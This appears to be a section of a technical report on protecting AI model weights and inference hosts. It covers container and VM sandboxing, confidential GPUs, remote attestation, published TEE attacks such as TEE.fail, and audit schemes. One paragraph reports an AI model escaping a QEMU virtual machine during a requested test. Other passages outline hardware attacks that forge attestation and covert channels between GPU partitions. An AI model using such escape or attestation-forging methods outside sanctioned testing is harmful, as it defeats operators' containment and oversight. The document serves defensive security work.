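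Toolkits and build tools had the most confirmed flaws, both in total and per function. This group includes NVIDIA's toolkit and similar software for other hardware, so the result fits the view that hardware support weakens the isolation between sandbox and host. The AI sandboxes had only 19 functions to examine, too few to conclude that they are safer.

The confirmed flaw in an AI sandbox was in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. Code in the sandbox could make a download of its workspace include files from outside it. Users need downloads to get an agent's work out of the sandbox, and nearly every practical sandbox has a similar feature. Pouch, another container system, avoids some of these flaws by refusing certain file operations, which breaks some legitimate uses.

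### Are containers a security boundary?

Security specialists often say that containers are not a security boundary. Wiz makes the more careful claim that containers "should not be relied upon as the sole means of isolation", and recommends at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, wherever customers share hardware.

In 2018, Lin and colleagues tried 88 published exploits from inside Docker containers with default settings, and 50 of them (56.82 percent) worked. But many of the exploits attacked a web application or server inside the container and did not threaten the host. Of the 37 that aimed to gain root privileges, 11 broke through the container's isolation. The exploits date from 2016 and 2017, and both Docker and the kernel have changed since, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

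It also found that capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control blocked more of these attacks than namespaces and cgroups did. An operator who turns off the filters to make a program work therefore loses much of the protection. But containers do provide some protection, since most of the 37 attacks failed.

Containers can fail through unsafe settings, kernel flaws, and flaws in the container runtime, according to *Towards Improving Container Security*. The study examined 59 CVEs in 11 runtimes and found nine public escape exploits, all of which used a part of the host that had leaked into the container. A virtual machine helps with all three kinds of failure because the container's kernel and runtime can be inside it. A tenant who exploited NVIDIAScape in a virtual machine with its own copy of the toolkit would have gained root access to that virtual machine, not to the host.

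However, virtual machines also have flaws. Baviskar and colleagues describe an automated test that found 35 previously unknown vulnerabilities in QEMU and VirtualBox, two programs that simulate hardware for virtual machines. In August 2026, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to escape from a standard QEMU virtual machine. The model escaped three times, according to the company's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes the conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has "simply too much attack surface".

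The test is a serious warning for anyone who evaluates models' hacking skills. It doesn't justify going back to containers, because a model that can find flaws in QEMU and KVM can also look for flaws in the much larger set of kernel functions that a container exposes. The test used an ordinary virtual machine on a developer's computer, so it doesn't show how well Firecracker would have held up against the attack. It is a good reason to remove every unnecessary device from the virtual machine and to keep secrets and outside connections off the host.

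The better objection to virtual machines is their overhead, though for ordinary code this has become small, since Firecracker can start one in a fraction of a second. Lu and colleagues object that installing virtual machines requires high privileges, which they call infeasible in cloud environments. That is too strong, because the company E2B already sells Firecracker-based cloud sandboxes for agents. But a customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine can create others inside it only if the provider allows nested virtualization, the feature that exposed DigitalOcean's host memory in November.

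Virtual machines can require much more hardware when workloads use GPUs, because each virtual machine is usually assigned a whole GPU. If five customers each need a GPU for a fifth of the time, containers could let them take turns on one, while five permanent virtual machines would need five. Some GPUs can be partitioned in hardware, which reduces this waste. Firecracker's short list of devices was also not designed for GPUs, so operators generally use QEMU or another full-featured program and lose part of the security advantage of a small virtual machine.

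The right choice therefore depends on whose code is running and what else is on the machine. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop can reasonably use Landlock and seccomp, because developers are more likely to leave a sandbox on if it starts in milliseconds. But Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines for hostile code from several tenants. A company that runs vLLM for its own users, from images it built and signed, can keep the engine in a well-configured container if it patches the driver and toolkit quickly. A provider that lets customers bring their own GPU containers should give each customer a separate virtual machine with whole GPUs, even if some sit idle. Otherwise, one malicious image could expose every customer's weights on that host.

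## Hardware-isolated environments that protect the model from the host

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose contents the host's operating system can't read or alter. Unlike a sandbox, it is designed to protect against the kernel, the hypervisor and anyone with root access, so the processor has to enforce the isolation. A TEE doesn't restrict the code inside it, so an operator who distrusts both the host and the code also needs a sandbox.

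A typical customer is a company that wants to run secret weights on rented GPUs. It can encrypt the weights on the provider's disk, but the inference engine needs them decrypted in memory, where the provider's administrators can normally read them. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by computing on the data without decrypting it. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times, which rules it out for language models.

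### Protected processes and protected virtual machines

When a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) writes to memory, the processor encrypts the data with a key that the host never has. The processor decrypts the data when the program reads it back. A host kernel that reads the same memory gets only ciphertext or an error.

| Technology | What it protects | Software inside that the owner still has to trust |
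|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One process, called an enclave | The program and a thin supporting layer |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The program and the virtual machine's entire operating system |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The same as for TDX |

SGX requires trusting the least software, but it is awkward to use because the kernel is outside the enclave and the program has to leave the enclave for many system calls. Chrapek and colleagues ran their models on Gramine, a layer that intercepts these calls and handles some of them inside the enclave. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the owner can run standard Linux and an unmodified inference engine in a confidential virtual machine, but a serious flaw in that machine's operating system can expose the weights.

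Trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect only memory, so the owner has to encrypt files and network traffic in software. The host can still switch the machine off, so TEEs don't protect availability.

### How a prompt reaches a confidential GPU

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that it works only alongside a processor that supports TDX or AMD's SEV. The processor must be protected too because prompts and weights pass through its memory before reaching the GPU, and it runs the GPU's driver.

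Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the design. A prompt takes roughly this route:

1. The user's device encrypts the prompt. The host's kernel delivers network packets that it can't read.
2. The engine, inside the confidential virtual machine, decrypts the prompt and splits it into tokens.
3. The GPU can't access the virtual machine's private memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the tokens again with a key that it shares with the GPU. It puts them in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the host can read.
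4. The GPU copies the tokens, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. A hardware firewall keeps the host out of this region.
5. The GPU computes on the decrypted data and returns the result through the staging buffer, again in encrypted form.

According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. An attacker would have to open the chip package to read the memory. Without NVLink encryption, data has to travel between confidential H100s through the host processor at a much lower speed, which is a serious limitation for a model that needs several GPUs.

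The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the 810-gigabyte model described earlier. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

### Remote attestation, step by step

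A remote customer can't see whether a virtual machine is running in a TEE or the host is imitating one, but remote attestation provides evidence. A company might use this evidence when it stores encrypted weights on a provider's disk and keeps the decryption key on its own key server.

1. **Measure.** As the confidential virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The GPU does the same with its firmware and settings. Secure boot blocks unapproved software, while measurement records what started so that someone elsewhere can judge it.
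2. **Sign.** The key server sends a random number, which prevents the host from replaying an old report. The processor and the GPU each return a report signed with a key that depends on a secret in the chip. NVIDIA's report contains 64 measurement records.
3. **Check the signer.** The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It uses its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver.
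4. **Compare.** The verifier compares the measurements with expected values. NVIDIA publishes these for its drivers and firmware, but whoever builds the virtual machine's image has to supply the values for that image.
5. **Release the key.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory.

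The comparison detects changes only to the files included in the measurement. If the measurement covers the kernel but the engine comes from an unmeasured disk, the host can replace the engine with one that copies the weights. The owner therefore has to include the engine and its settings in the measured image. Every update then changes the hash, so the owner also has to approve new expected values, which happens regularly with a program that changes as often as vLLM.

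NVIDIA notes that attestation normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests. This also means that, like the signature checks described earlier, it can't reveal a later break-in. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the engine would be running code in the same environment as the decrypted weights. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct.

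### What confidential inference costs

Chrapek and colleagues compared processors and GPUs in 2025. They ran Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two Intel servers. With one processor, inference was 4.8 to 6.2 percent slower with SGX than on an unprotected machine, and 5.5 to 10.7 percent slower with TDX. Part of TDX's overhead came from the virtual machine itself, which added 1.8 to 5.4 percent even without encryption. Across their main tests, the processor TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10 percent and increased the delay per token by less than 20 percent.

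When a model needed two processors, TDX's overhead rose to between 12 and 24 percent. SGX's reached 230 percent, mainly because SGX could put all of a program's data in the memory attached to one processor. On a rented H100, confidential mode reduced the throughput of the 7-billion-parameter model by 4.4 to 7.5 percent, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on the newer H200.

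CPUs can still be cheaper for light use. At the prices Chrapek and colleagues used, generating a token on a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as on a CPU with TDX, but the difference disappeared at a batch size of 128.

Newer measurements vary more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on Google's cloud for Mozilla. Confidential mode lengthened the average wait for the first token by 21.8 percent for Mistral-7B and 27.8 percent for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. It reduced throughput by 15 and 17.5 percent compared with normal operation. They report these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the confidential throughput. Their figures are useful for planning how much extra hardware to buy. For example, an operator would need about 118 confidential GPUs to replace 100 ordinary ones running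 Mistral-7B.

Much of the variation may come from software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 percent on well-configured B200s, but 30 to 40 percent with some standard inference software. They traced much of the difference to the commands that start GPU programs. Each command took 3.45 microseconds normally but 15.7 in confidential mode, because it had to cross an encrypted channel.

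Their test program used 181 commands to generate one token for each user in a batch:

Added time for the commands: 181 × (15.7 − 3.45) ≈ 2,200 microseconds

Total added time: 6,358 − 2,644 = 3,714 microseconds

The commands therefore account for about 60 percent of the slowdown. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the sequence as a single unit, called a CUDA graph, and started it with one command, confidential mode added only 89 microseconds, or about 4 percent. Training was harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data, and the performance loss on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent.

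| Study | Hardware | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4.4 to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 to 7.5% |

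NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but the average loss across the 14 settings in its own table is nearly 4 percent. Operators should also test carefully, because earlier programs can leave the GPU in an abnormal state that distorts the results. In one of Asad and Grunseid's early runs, this made a 2 percent loss appear to be 16 percent, so they restarted the machine before each later measurement.

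Cheaper graphics cards have no confidential mode. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) instead put the most sensitive parts of a small test model in an SGX enclave and ran the rest on an unprotected GPU. The model generated 8.4 tokens per second with this split, compared with 17.4 on the GPU alone and 1.8 in the enclave alone.

### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues tested whether a hostile host could learn anything from the traffic between a confidential virtual machine and an H100. NVIDIA has published few details of the design, so they reconstructed it from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages.

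Researchers found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the surrounding metadata readable. A hostile host can see when commands pass and can change the markers that show which command comes next. Changing these markers might cause the GPU to repeat, reorder or skip commands. The signals that report when the GPU has finished erasing old data are also unprotected. The duration of a large transfer reveals something about its size.

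The firewall hid most of the GPU's control registers, but 1,042 of about 4.2 million positions still returned values to the host. Gu and colleagues could not determine what all of these were for, and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

None of these leaks exposed a prompt or the weights. However, prompts and weights travel mainly through closed-source CUDA software, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how NVIDIA protects that route. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the surrounding information as well as the commands.

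### PAGE404 and the partitioning of GPUs

Confidential mode protects a tenant from the host. Another NVIDIA feature, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), is meant to protect tenants from each other by dividing one GPU into partitions, each with its own computing units and memory. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU, still share some hardware and the driver.

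The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each block of data in the CPU's memory. By default, the driver moves a block into the GPU's faster memory after 256 accesses. All partitions share a limited pool of counters. The driver also takes longer to move one tenant's data when it is busy with another's, so an attacker can detect when this happens by repeatedly triggering moves and timing them.

The attacker could use these delays to identify a neighbor's language model with an accuracy of around 90 percent or more, and to estimate the number of tokens a model had processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The attack didn't reveal the text of prompts, but the length of a prompt and the choice of model can be sensitive too.

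Two cooperating programs in separate partitions could also use the counters to exchange about 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, leaking 810 gigabytes of weights would take 24 years, but leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take 0.03 seconds.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue, saying that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't require tenants to share it, and in their experiments the attack worked between partitions of a single GH200. The leaked information is coarse, as NVIDIA says, but a provider that promises to hide its customers' activity from each other should still give each customer a whole GPU.

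### A device in the memory slot

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine could defeat the processor TEEs by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. The interposer could observe or redirect the encrypted data.

The attacks exploit memory encryption on server processors, which produces the same ciphertext each time a program writes the same data to the same address. An attacker who knows what some of the data must be can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and recognize them later. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel dropped this feature on servers to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

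Chuang and colleagues used such a dictionary to steal the key that signs Intel's attestation reports. To sign a report, the processor looks up a series of table entries, each of which depends on part of the secret key. The interposer recorded which entries the processor read, and the recordings from one signature were enough to recover the key. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a similar set-up. The attack also required control of the host's kernel, which a dishonest operator already has.

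Chuang and colleagues could use the stolen key to sign a report for any software on any computer, including one without a TEE. The key came from a fully updated machine, so verifiers had no reason to reject it. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA report from someone else's GPU as their own. Two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection.

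| Attack | Disclosed | Access needed | Technology affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 30, 2025 | Interposer for older DDR4 memory | SGX |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Interposer for DDR4 memory | SGX and SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 28, 2025 | Interposer for current DDR5 memory | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | May 2026 | Software only | SEV-SNP on AMD's EPYC Milan |

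WireTap yielded a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about networks that anyone can join. Battering RAM interferes with memory instead of only observing it, by making two addresses lead to the same location. The Hacker News (2025) reported that this let attackers read and write SGX-protected data and add a backdoor to a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP.

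The last attack in the table needs no interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes running custom code on the security processor inside an EPYC Milan chip and extracting the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret can sign reports for firmware that the chip isn't running. A report that a Milan chip is running the latest firmware is therefore weak evidence unless the owner trusts the operator.

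### What the makers exclude

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this kind remain outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says that the company plans no mitigations for a similar attack. A software update wouldn't be enough, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects to threat models that exclude physical access. The objection is strong where customers use a TEE because they distrust the operator, who owns the building and the machines. Under such a threat model, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the customer distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor but trusts it not to tamper with the hardware.

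The exclusion is easier to defend for a well-guarded data center, where few people can open a server unnoticed. After TEE.fail, some services began to check where a machine is or to accept only specific processors. For the company with the key server, the requirement might read:

> The key server shall release the key that decrypts the weights only after it receives new reports from the processor and the GPU, matches both to approved measurements, and finds the processor's identity on a list of machines in inspected data centers.

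The list would defeat a report signed with a key stolen from a processor elsewhere. It wouldn't help if someone attacked a processor on the list.

### A GPU that shuts out its own host

The SL5 draft goes further by requiring the AI chip to protect itself. The relevant entry in NIST's catalogue, SC-49, requires organizations to use hardware to separate "security domains" that they name themselves. The draft names the AI chip's secure environment and the host as these domains. The chip must block the host from accessing memory that holds sensitive data. The chip must also control this setting itself, and even an administrator with full privileges on the host must be unable to override it.

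A chip that protects the model from the host must block the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and encrypt the results before restoring access. It must also encrypt its connections to other chips, keep its keys in a dedicated component, and resist physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted.

Thiergart and colleagues find that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's TEE. TEE.fail shows why this is dangerous, since its attack got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU. If the owner could send encrypted weights directly to a GPU that enforced its own rules, a stolen Intel key would no longer be enough to expose them. The attack's memory interposer would also be harder to use, because a data-center GPU's memory is in the same package as the chip.

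The research design Ascend-CC already excludes the processor from its trusted components, but commercial chips take years to develop. The draft therefore tells AI companies to approach chip makers during the planning of a new design. Until commercial chips also exclude the processor, a company can meet SC-49 only in part.

### Apple's published system images

Attestation helps a user only if someone can say what the measured software does. A company that rents a server knows what its own software image contains, but a user of an AI service doesn't know what is in the provider's. Apple addressed this problem with Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too large for its phones and computers.

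Apple records a measurement of every production version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. Before a user's device sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in the log. Apple also publishes the software images, so outside researchers can compare them with the log, examine how the software works, and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

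Apple's design differs from a confidential virtual machine because the user has to trust Apple's operating system. To guard against an untrustworthy administrator, Apple leaves out tools an administrator would need, such as remote login, and lets outsiders confirm their absence. If Apple secretly installed a different system on one server, users' devices would refuse to send it requests, as long as the server's hardware reported the system's measurement accurately.

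Publication makes deception much riskier but has limits. Apple allowed itself up to 90 days between adding a version to the log and publishing its image, so devices could rely on software that no outsider had yet examined. It released source code for only some components, which makes the rest slower to study. Apple also designs the chips that sign the reports, so users still depend on its hardware and its checks for tampering.

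### Does attestation make trust in the operator unnecessary?

Sellers of confidential computing often suggest that a customer no longer has to trust the operator. The table shows whether this is true for a rented host with a confidential virtual machine and GPU. The key server in this setup follows the five steps above but keeps no list of approved processors.

| What a dishonest operator might try | Result |
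|---|---|
| Log in as root and read the virtual machine's memory | Fails, because root gets only ciphertext or an error |
| Replace the engine with one that copies the weights | Fails if the measurement covers the engine |
| Exploit a flaw in the approved engine | Can succeed, because the startup measurement still matches |
| Record the timing and size of GPU traffic | Reveals some activity, but no known text or weights |
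| Install an interposer | Can succeed on affected processors |
| Forge a report with a key stolen from another processor | Can succeed until the maker revokes the key |
| Switch the machine off | Succeeds |

The protections in the first two rows are valuable because reading memory and replacing software are the easiest ways for an insider to steal weights. They also obstruct an intruder who has taken over the host's kernel. The TEE.fail attack requires control of both the kernel and the hardware, so if a provider assigns these to different people, two employees would have to collude to carry it out.

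But separating the jobs can't protect a customer from the company itself, which can order both employees to cooperate, or from a government that can compel the company. With attestation, the customer therefore has to trust fewer people at the operator, but still some. The customer must also trust the chip makers and whoever wrote and checked the measured software.

A company that rents machines from a large cloud provider can reasonably use a TEE to protect against rogue administrators and intruders. It should not send secret weights to an unknown provider based only on an attestation report, because that provider could forge one with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment.

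## How the requirements are audited

An audit is a documented check of whether a system meets set criteria, done by someone independent of the work under review. Companies also use the word loosely for checks that have other purposes.

| Activity | What happens | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A program compares installed software and open ports with a list of known flaws | The host has, or doesn't seem to have, flaws on that list |
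| Penetration test | Specialists try to break in within an agreed time and agreed limits | They got in by a particular route, or failed within those limits |
| Audit | An independent person gathers evidence for each criterion | The system met or didn't meet each criterion |
| Certification | A certification body reviews the results of an audit and issues a certificate for a fixed period | The body accepts that the system conformed to a standard |
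| Self-declaration | The operator states that it conforms | The operator was willing to say so |

The LMCache flaw described earlier shows how scans, penetration tests and audits differ. On October 6, the day before JFrog disclosed the flaw, a scanner would have missed it because it wasn't on any list of known flaws. A penetration tester might have noticed the open socket and worked out an attack. An auditor whose criteria included a list of approved ports would have failed the host for the open socket, even without knowing about the flaw.

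### One requirement, from scope to retest

Suppose a company runs vLLM under Kubernetes on 2,000 GPU hosts, and an auditor has to determine whether any inference container runs as root.

They first agree on the scope, because "inference container" could mean only the engine or also the cache server beside it. They include every container that handles prompts, weights or the KV cache. The container that installs NVIDIA's driver needs root, so they leave it out and the company records it as an exception.

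The criterion must also be exact. Linux identifies root by user ID 0, but Kubernetes can map ID 0 inside a container to an ordinary account on the host, so the auditor must decide in advance whether such a container passes. In this example it fails, because the criterion is that no process may have user ID 0 inside the container.

NIST's guide to assessing its controls, SP 800-53A, describes three methods of gathering evidence.

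| Method | What the auditor does here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the company's policy, its exceptions and its Kubernetes files, where `runAsNonRoot: true` should appear | A container that someone started from a different file |
| Interview | Asks the engineers who deploy models what happens when an image needs root | Anything they have forgotten or prefer not to mention |
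| Test | Lists the processes in each container with their user IDs, then tries to start a harmless container as root, which Kubernetes should refuse | Hosts outside the sample, and containers that have already finished |

The methods work best together. For example, if an engineer mentions that researchers start experiments with their own script, the auditor knows to test the hosts used for those experiments too.

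Logging in to 2,000 hosts would take too long, so the auditor tests a random sample of 59. The list of hosts must be complete, because a host missing from it can't be sampled. The auditor could check the list against purchase records or the cloud provider's bill. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends a similar check for inventories of models, which auditors compare with training logs and deployment records.

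In this example, vLLM runs under an ordinary account on all 59 sampled hosts, but on three of them an LMCache container runs as root. The auditor writes a finding that states the criterion, the evidence, the cause and the risk. SP 800-53A calls this result "other than satisfied". The cause is that one team used LMCache's official image, and nobody had turned on a rule against root containers in that team's part of the cluster. Three hosts in 59 is about 5 percent, which suggests about 100 such hosts in total, but the sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 280.

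Repairing only the three hosts in the finding would leave the rest exposed. The company has to find every affected host, rebuild the image to run under a non-root account, and turn on Kubernetes' "restricted" policy, which blocks new root containers. The policy doesn't stop containers that are already running, so the company also has to replace those.

For the retest, the auditor draws a new random sample, because the company will almost certainly have repaired the three hosts it was told about. The auditor also tries again to start a container as root.

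### Tools that check settings

OpenSCAP, an open-source program, reads a checklist in a standard format and compares it with a host's installed packages, configuration files, file permissions and kernel settings. It can confirm, for instance, that SSH refuses root logins. kube-bench checks a Kubernetes installation against the CIS Benchmark for Kubernetes. It reads the command-line options of Kubernetes programs, their configuration files and the permissions on those files, so it can confirm that the kubelet rejects anonymous requests.

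OpenSCAP and kube-bench are not ideal for finding containers that run as root. The usual OpenSCAP checklists for Linux cover the host but not its containers, and many versions of kube-bench leave the recommendation on root containers for a person to check. An operator could therefore pass every automated check in both tools without testing whether any container runs as root. A short script that lists every running container and reads its processes' user IDs would be more useful.

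Audit tools can also create risks, because they often have access to sensitive systems. The March attack on LiteLLM came through Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security, which also makes kube-bench. Aqua said someone had used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, according to TechInformed, and LiteLLM's build process did not require a specific version of the scanner. Operators should limit audit tools to approved versions and narrow permissions, as they would any other software.

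### What a sample can miss

Suppose 5 percent of the hosts in a large fleet fail a requirement. Each randomly chosen host then has a 95 percent chance of passing, and the probability that a whole sample passes is:

25 hosts: 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

59 hosts: 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

If 100 of a company's 2,000 hosts break a rule, an auditor who checks a random sample of 25 hosts will find nothing wrong 28 percent of the time. The auditor needs a sample of at least 59 to reduce this risk to below 5 percent. If only 1 percent of hosts fail, the same confidence requires a sample of 299. A single failing host may be enough for an attacker, but a sample of 59 would miss it 97 percent of the time.

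Smaller fleets need smaller samples. If five of 100 hosts fail, a sample of 45 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This calculation assumes that the hosts are chosen at random, so it doesn't apply if the company picks them or the auditor takes them all from one cluster.

A program that checks every host removes sampling error, and running it often shortens how long a mistake can go undetected. If someone introduces a container that runs as root at a random moment, on average a yearly check of every host finds it after six months, while an hourly check finds it after half an hour.

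Continuous checks still miss hosts that aren't on the list and containers that start and finish between two checks. They also measure only what someone has configured them to measure. For example, a container that runs under an ordinary account but has the powerful capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN would pass a check for root. An attacker with root on the host can make the checking program report false results. Remote attestation makes this harder, but it normally covers only the software the host loaded at startup.

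### Four assessment schemes

Most operators choose a published audit scheme rather than commission an audit of a single requirement. These schemes differ in how precisely they define what an assessor has to check.

| Scheme | Requirement for the operating system | How the assessor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix, I&S-04 | "Harden host and guest OS, hypervisor or infrastructure control plane" according to best practices | "Determine if appropriate technical controls are in place to enforce and verify system hardening" |
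| HITRUST | Part of the general assessment, whose text is proprietary | Set out in HITRUST's assessment handbook |
| SOC 2, CC7.1 | Detect "changes to configurations that result in the introduction of new vulnerabilities" | No fixed step; the auditor designs a test of the company's own control |
| FedRAMP's older path, CM-6 | Settings in "the most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements" | Test "mechanisms that implement, monitor, and/or control system configuration settings" |

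According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and a questionnaire with 320 questions. A company can reach Level 1 of the STAR for AI program by publishing its own answers, while Level 2 requires an outside auditor to check its controls, so a customer has to ask which level a supplier holds.

The audit step in the table comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, which gives CIS Benchmarks as an example of suitable controls. The version for model providers has five steps for the same objective. Auditors examine the hardening policy, determine whether the company enforces secure settings, and verify yearly reviews, regular assessments and updates for new threats. None of the steps gives a sample size or a pass mark, so a lenient auditor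 could rely mostly on signed review documents instead of carrying out the full test for root containers.

The guidelines are more specific about tenants who share a model. Under I&S-06, auditors evaluate whether the provider regularly tests whether one customer can reach another's data through inference requests. This addresses the weakness that Shi and colleagues exploited in vLLM. The auditor has to review the provider's tests but doesn't have to repeat them.

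HITRUST, a US certification body, adds up to 44 AI-specific requirements to one of its general security assessments. They address 13 threats, including prompt injection and model theft. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the general assessment. Only organizations that provide a working AI product or platform can obtain it, so an open-source engine such as vLLM can't be certified on its own. Health companies may be able to inherit 85 percent of an assessment's requirements from a certified cloud provider. This avoids repeated audits of the same data center, but any mistake by the provider's assessor carries over to every customer's assessment.

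In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant follows the rules of the AICPA, the US accountants' association, and issues an opinion rather than a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months. Each company writes its own controls to meet broad criteria. One company might include a control that no inference container runs as root, which the accountant would test, but another might omit it and still receive a favorable opinion. Customers therefore need the list of controls and tests to know what was examined, and companies usually share it only under a confidentiality agreement.

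In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) also announced an AI assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, leaves general infrastructure security to SOC 2 and the international standard ISO 27001. Bregkou found that 104 of the AI Controls Matrix's 247 objectives have no counterpart in AIUC-1, and 97 of these gaps are deliberate. A customer who buys a certified agent should therefore ask for separate evidence about the execution host.

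### FedRAMP's move to continuous checks

FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, is replacing periodic audits with continuous checks. On its older path, Rev5, providers describe how they meet each control from SP 800-53, and assessors test the controls at set intervals. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) argued that automated checks could do most of this work for simple cloud-native services if providers no longer had to describe every control in writing.

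The new path, 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which describe results that a provider must achieve. Under FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*, the provider should list what it will check for each indicator, which checks are automatic and how often they run. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires regular assessments of whether these checks are complete and effective. For the root requirement, an assessor would spend less time logging in to sampled hosts and more time checking whether the company's script covers every container. An inference service with specialized drivers and models spread over several hosts may not count as simple, so its provider would probably still need many manual checks.

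Assessors on the new path verify the evidence but no longer give pass-or-fail verdicts, and government agencies decide whether to accept the risk, according to the consultancy Elevate's *FedRAMP 20X Assessment*. The audit firm Schellman says that quarterly check-ins replace the yearly rush of reporting, and that providers can use an existing SOC 2 report to enter at the lowest class. Any weakness in that report could then affect the government's first decision.

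The new rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, according to GRC Report's *Proof Over Paperwork*. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and expects existing Rev5 authorizations to end by late 2028. Approval will still take time, since FedRAMP notes that more than 150 other rules apply in addition to the indicators.

### What outsiders know about frontier developers

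External reviews, legal duties and expert estimates are the main kinds of evidence outsiders have about how well the developers of the most capable models protect their weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic have SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, but they don't publish the full SOC 2 reports. No frontier developer seems to have published a complete outside review of how it protects its model weights. A certificate shows that an auditor examined some of a company's systems, but outsiders often can't tell whether those included the machines that hold unreleased models.

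The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 establish what developers must do or disclose, but they don't show how secure developers are. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that violate the AI Act's cybersecurity duty. SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Developers can remove details from the published version to protect their security, and the law doesn't require an outside audit.

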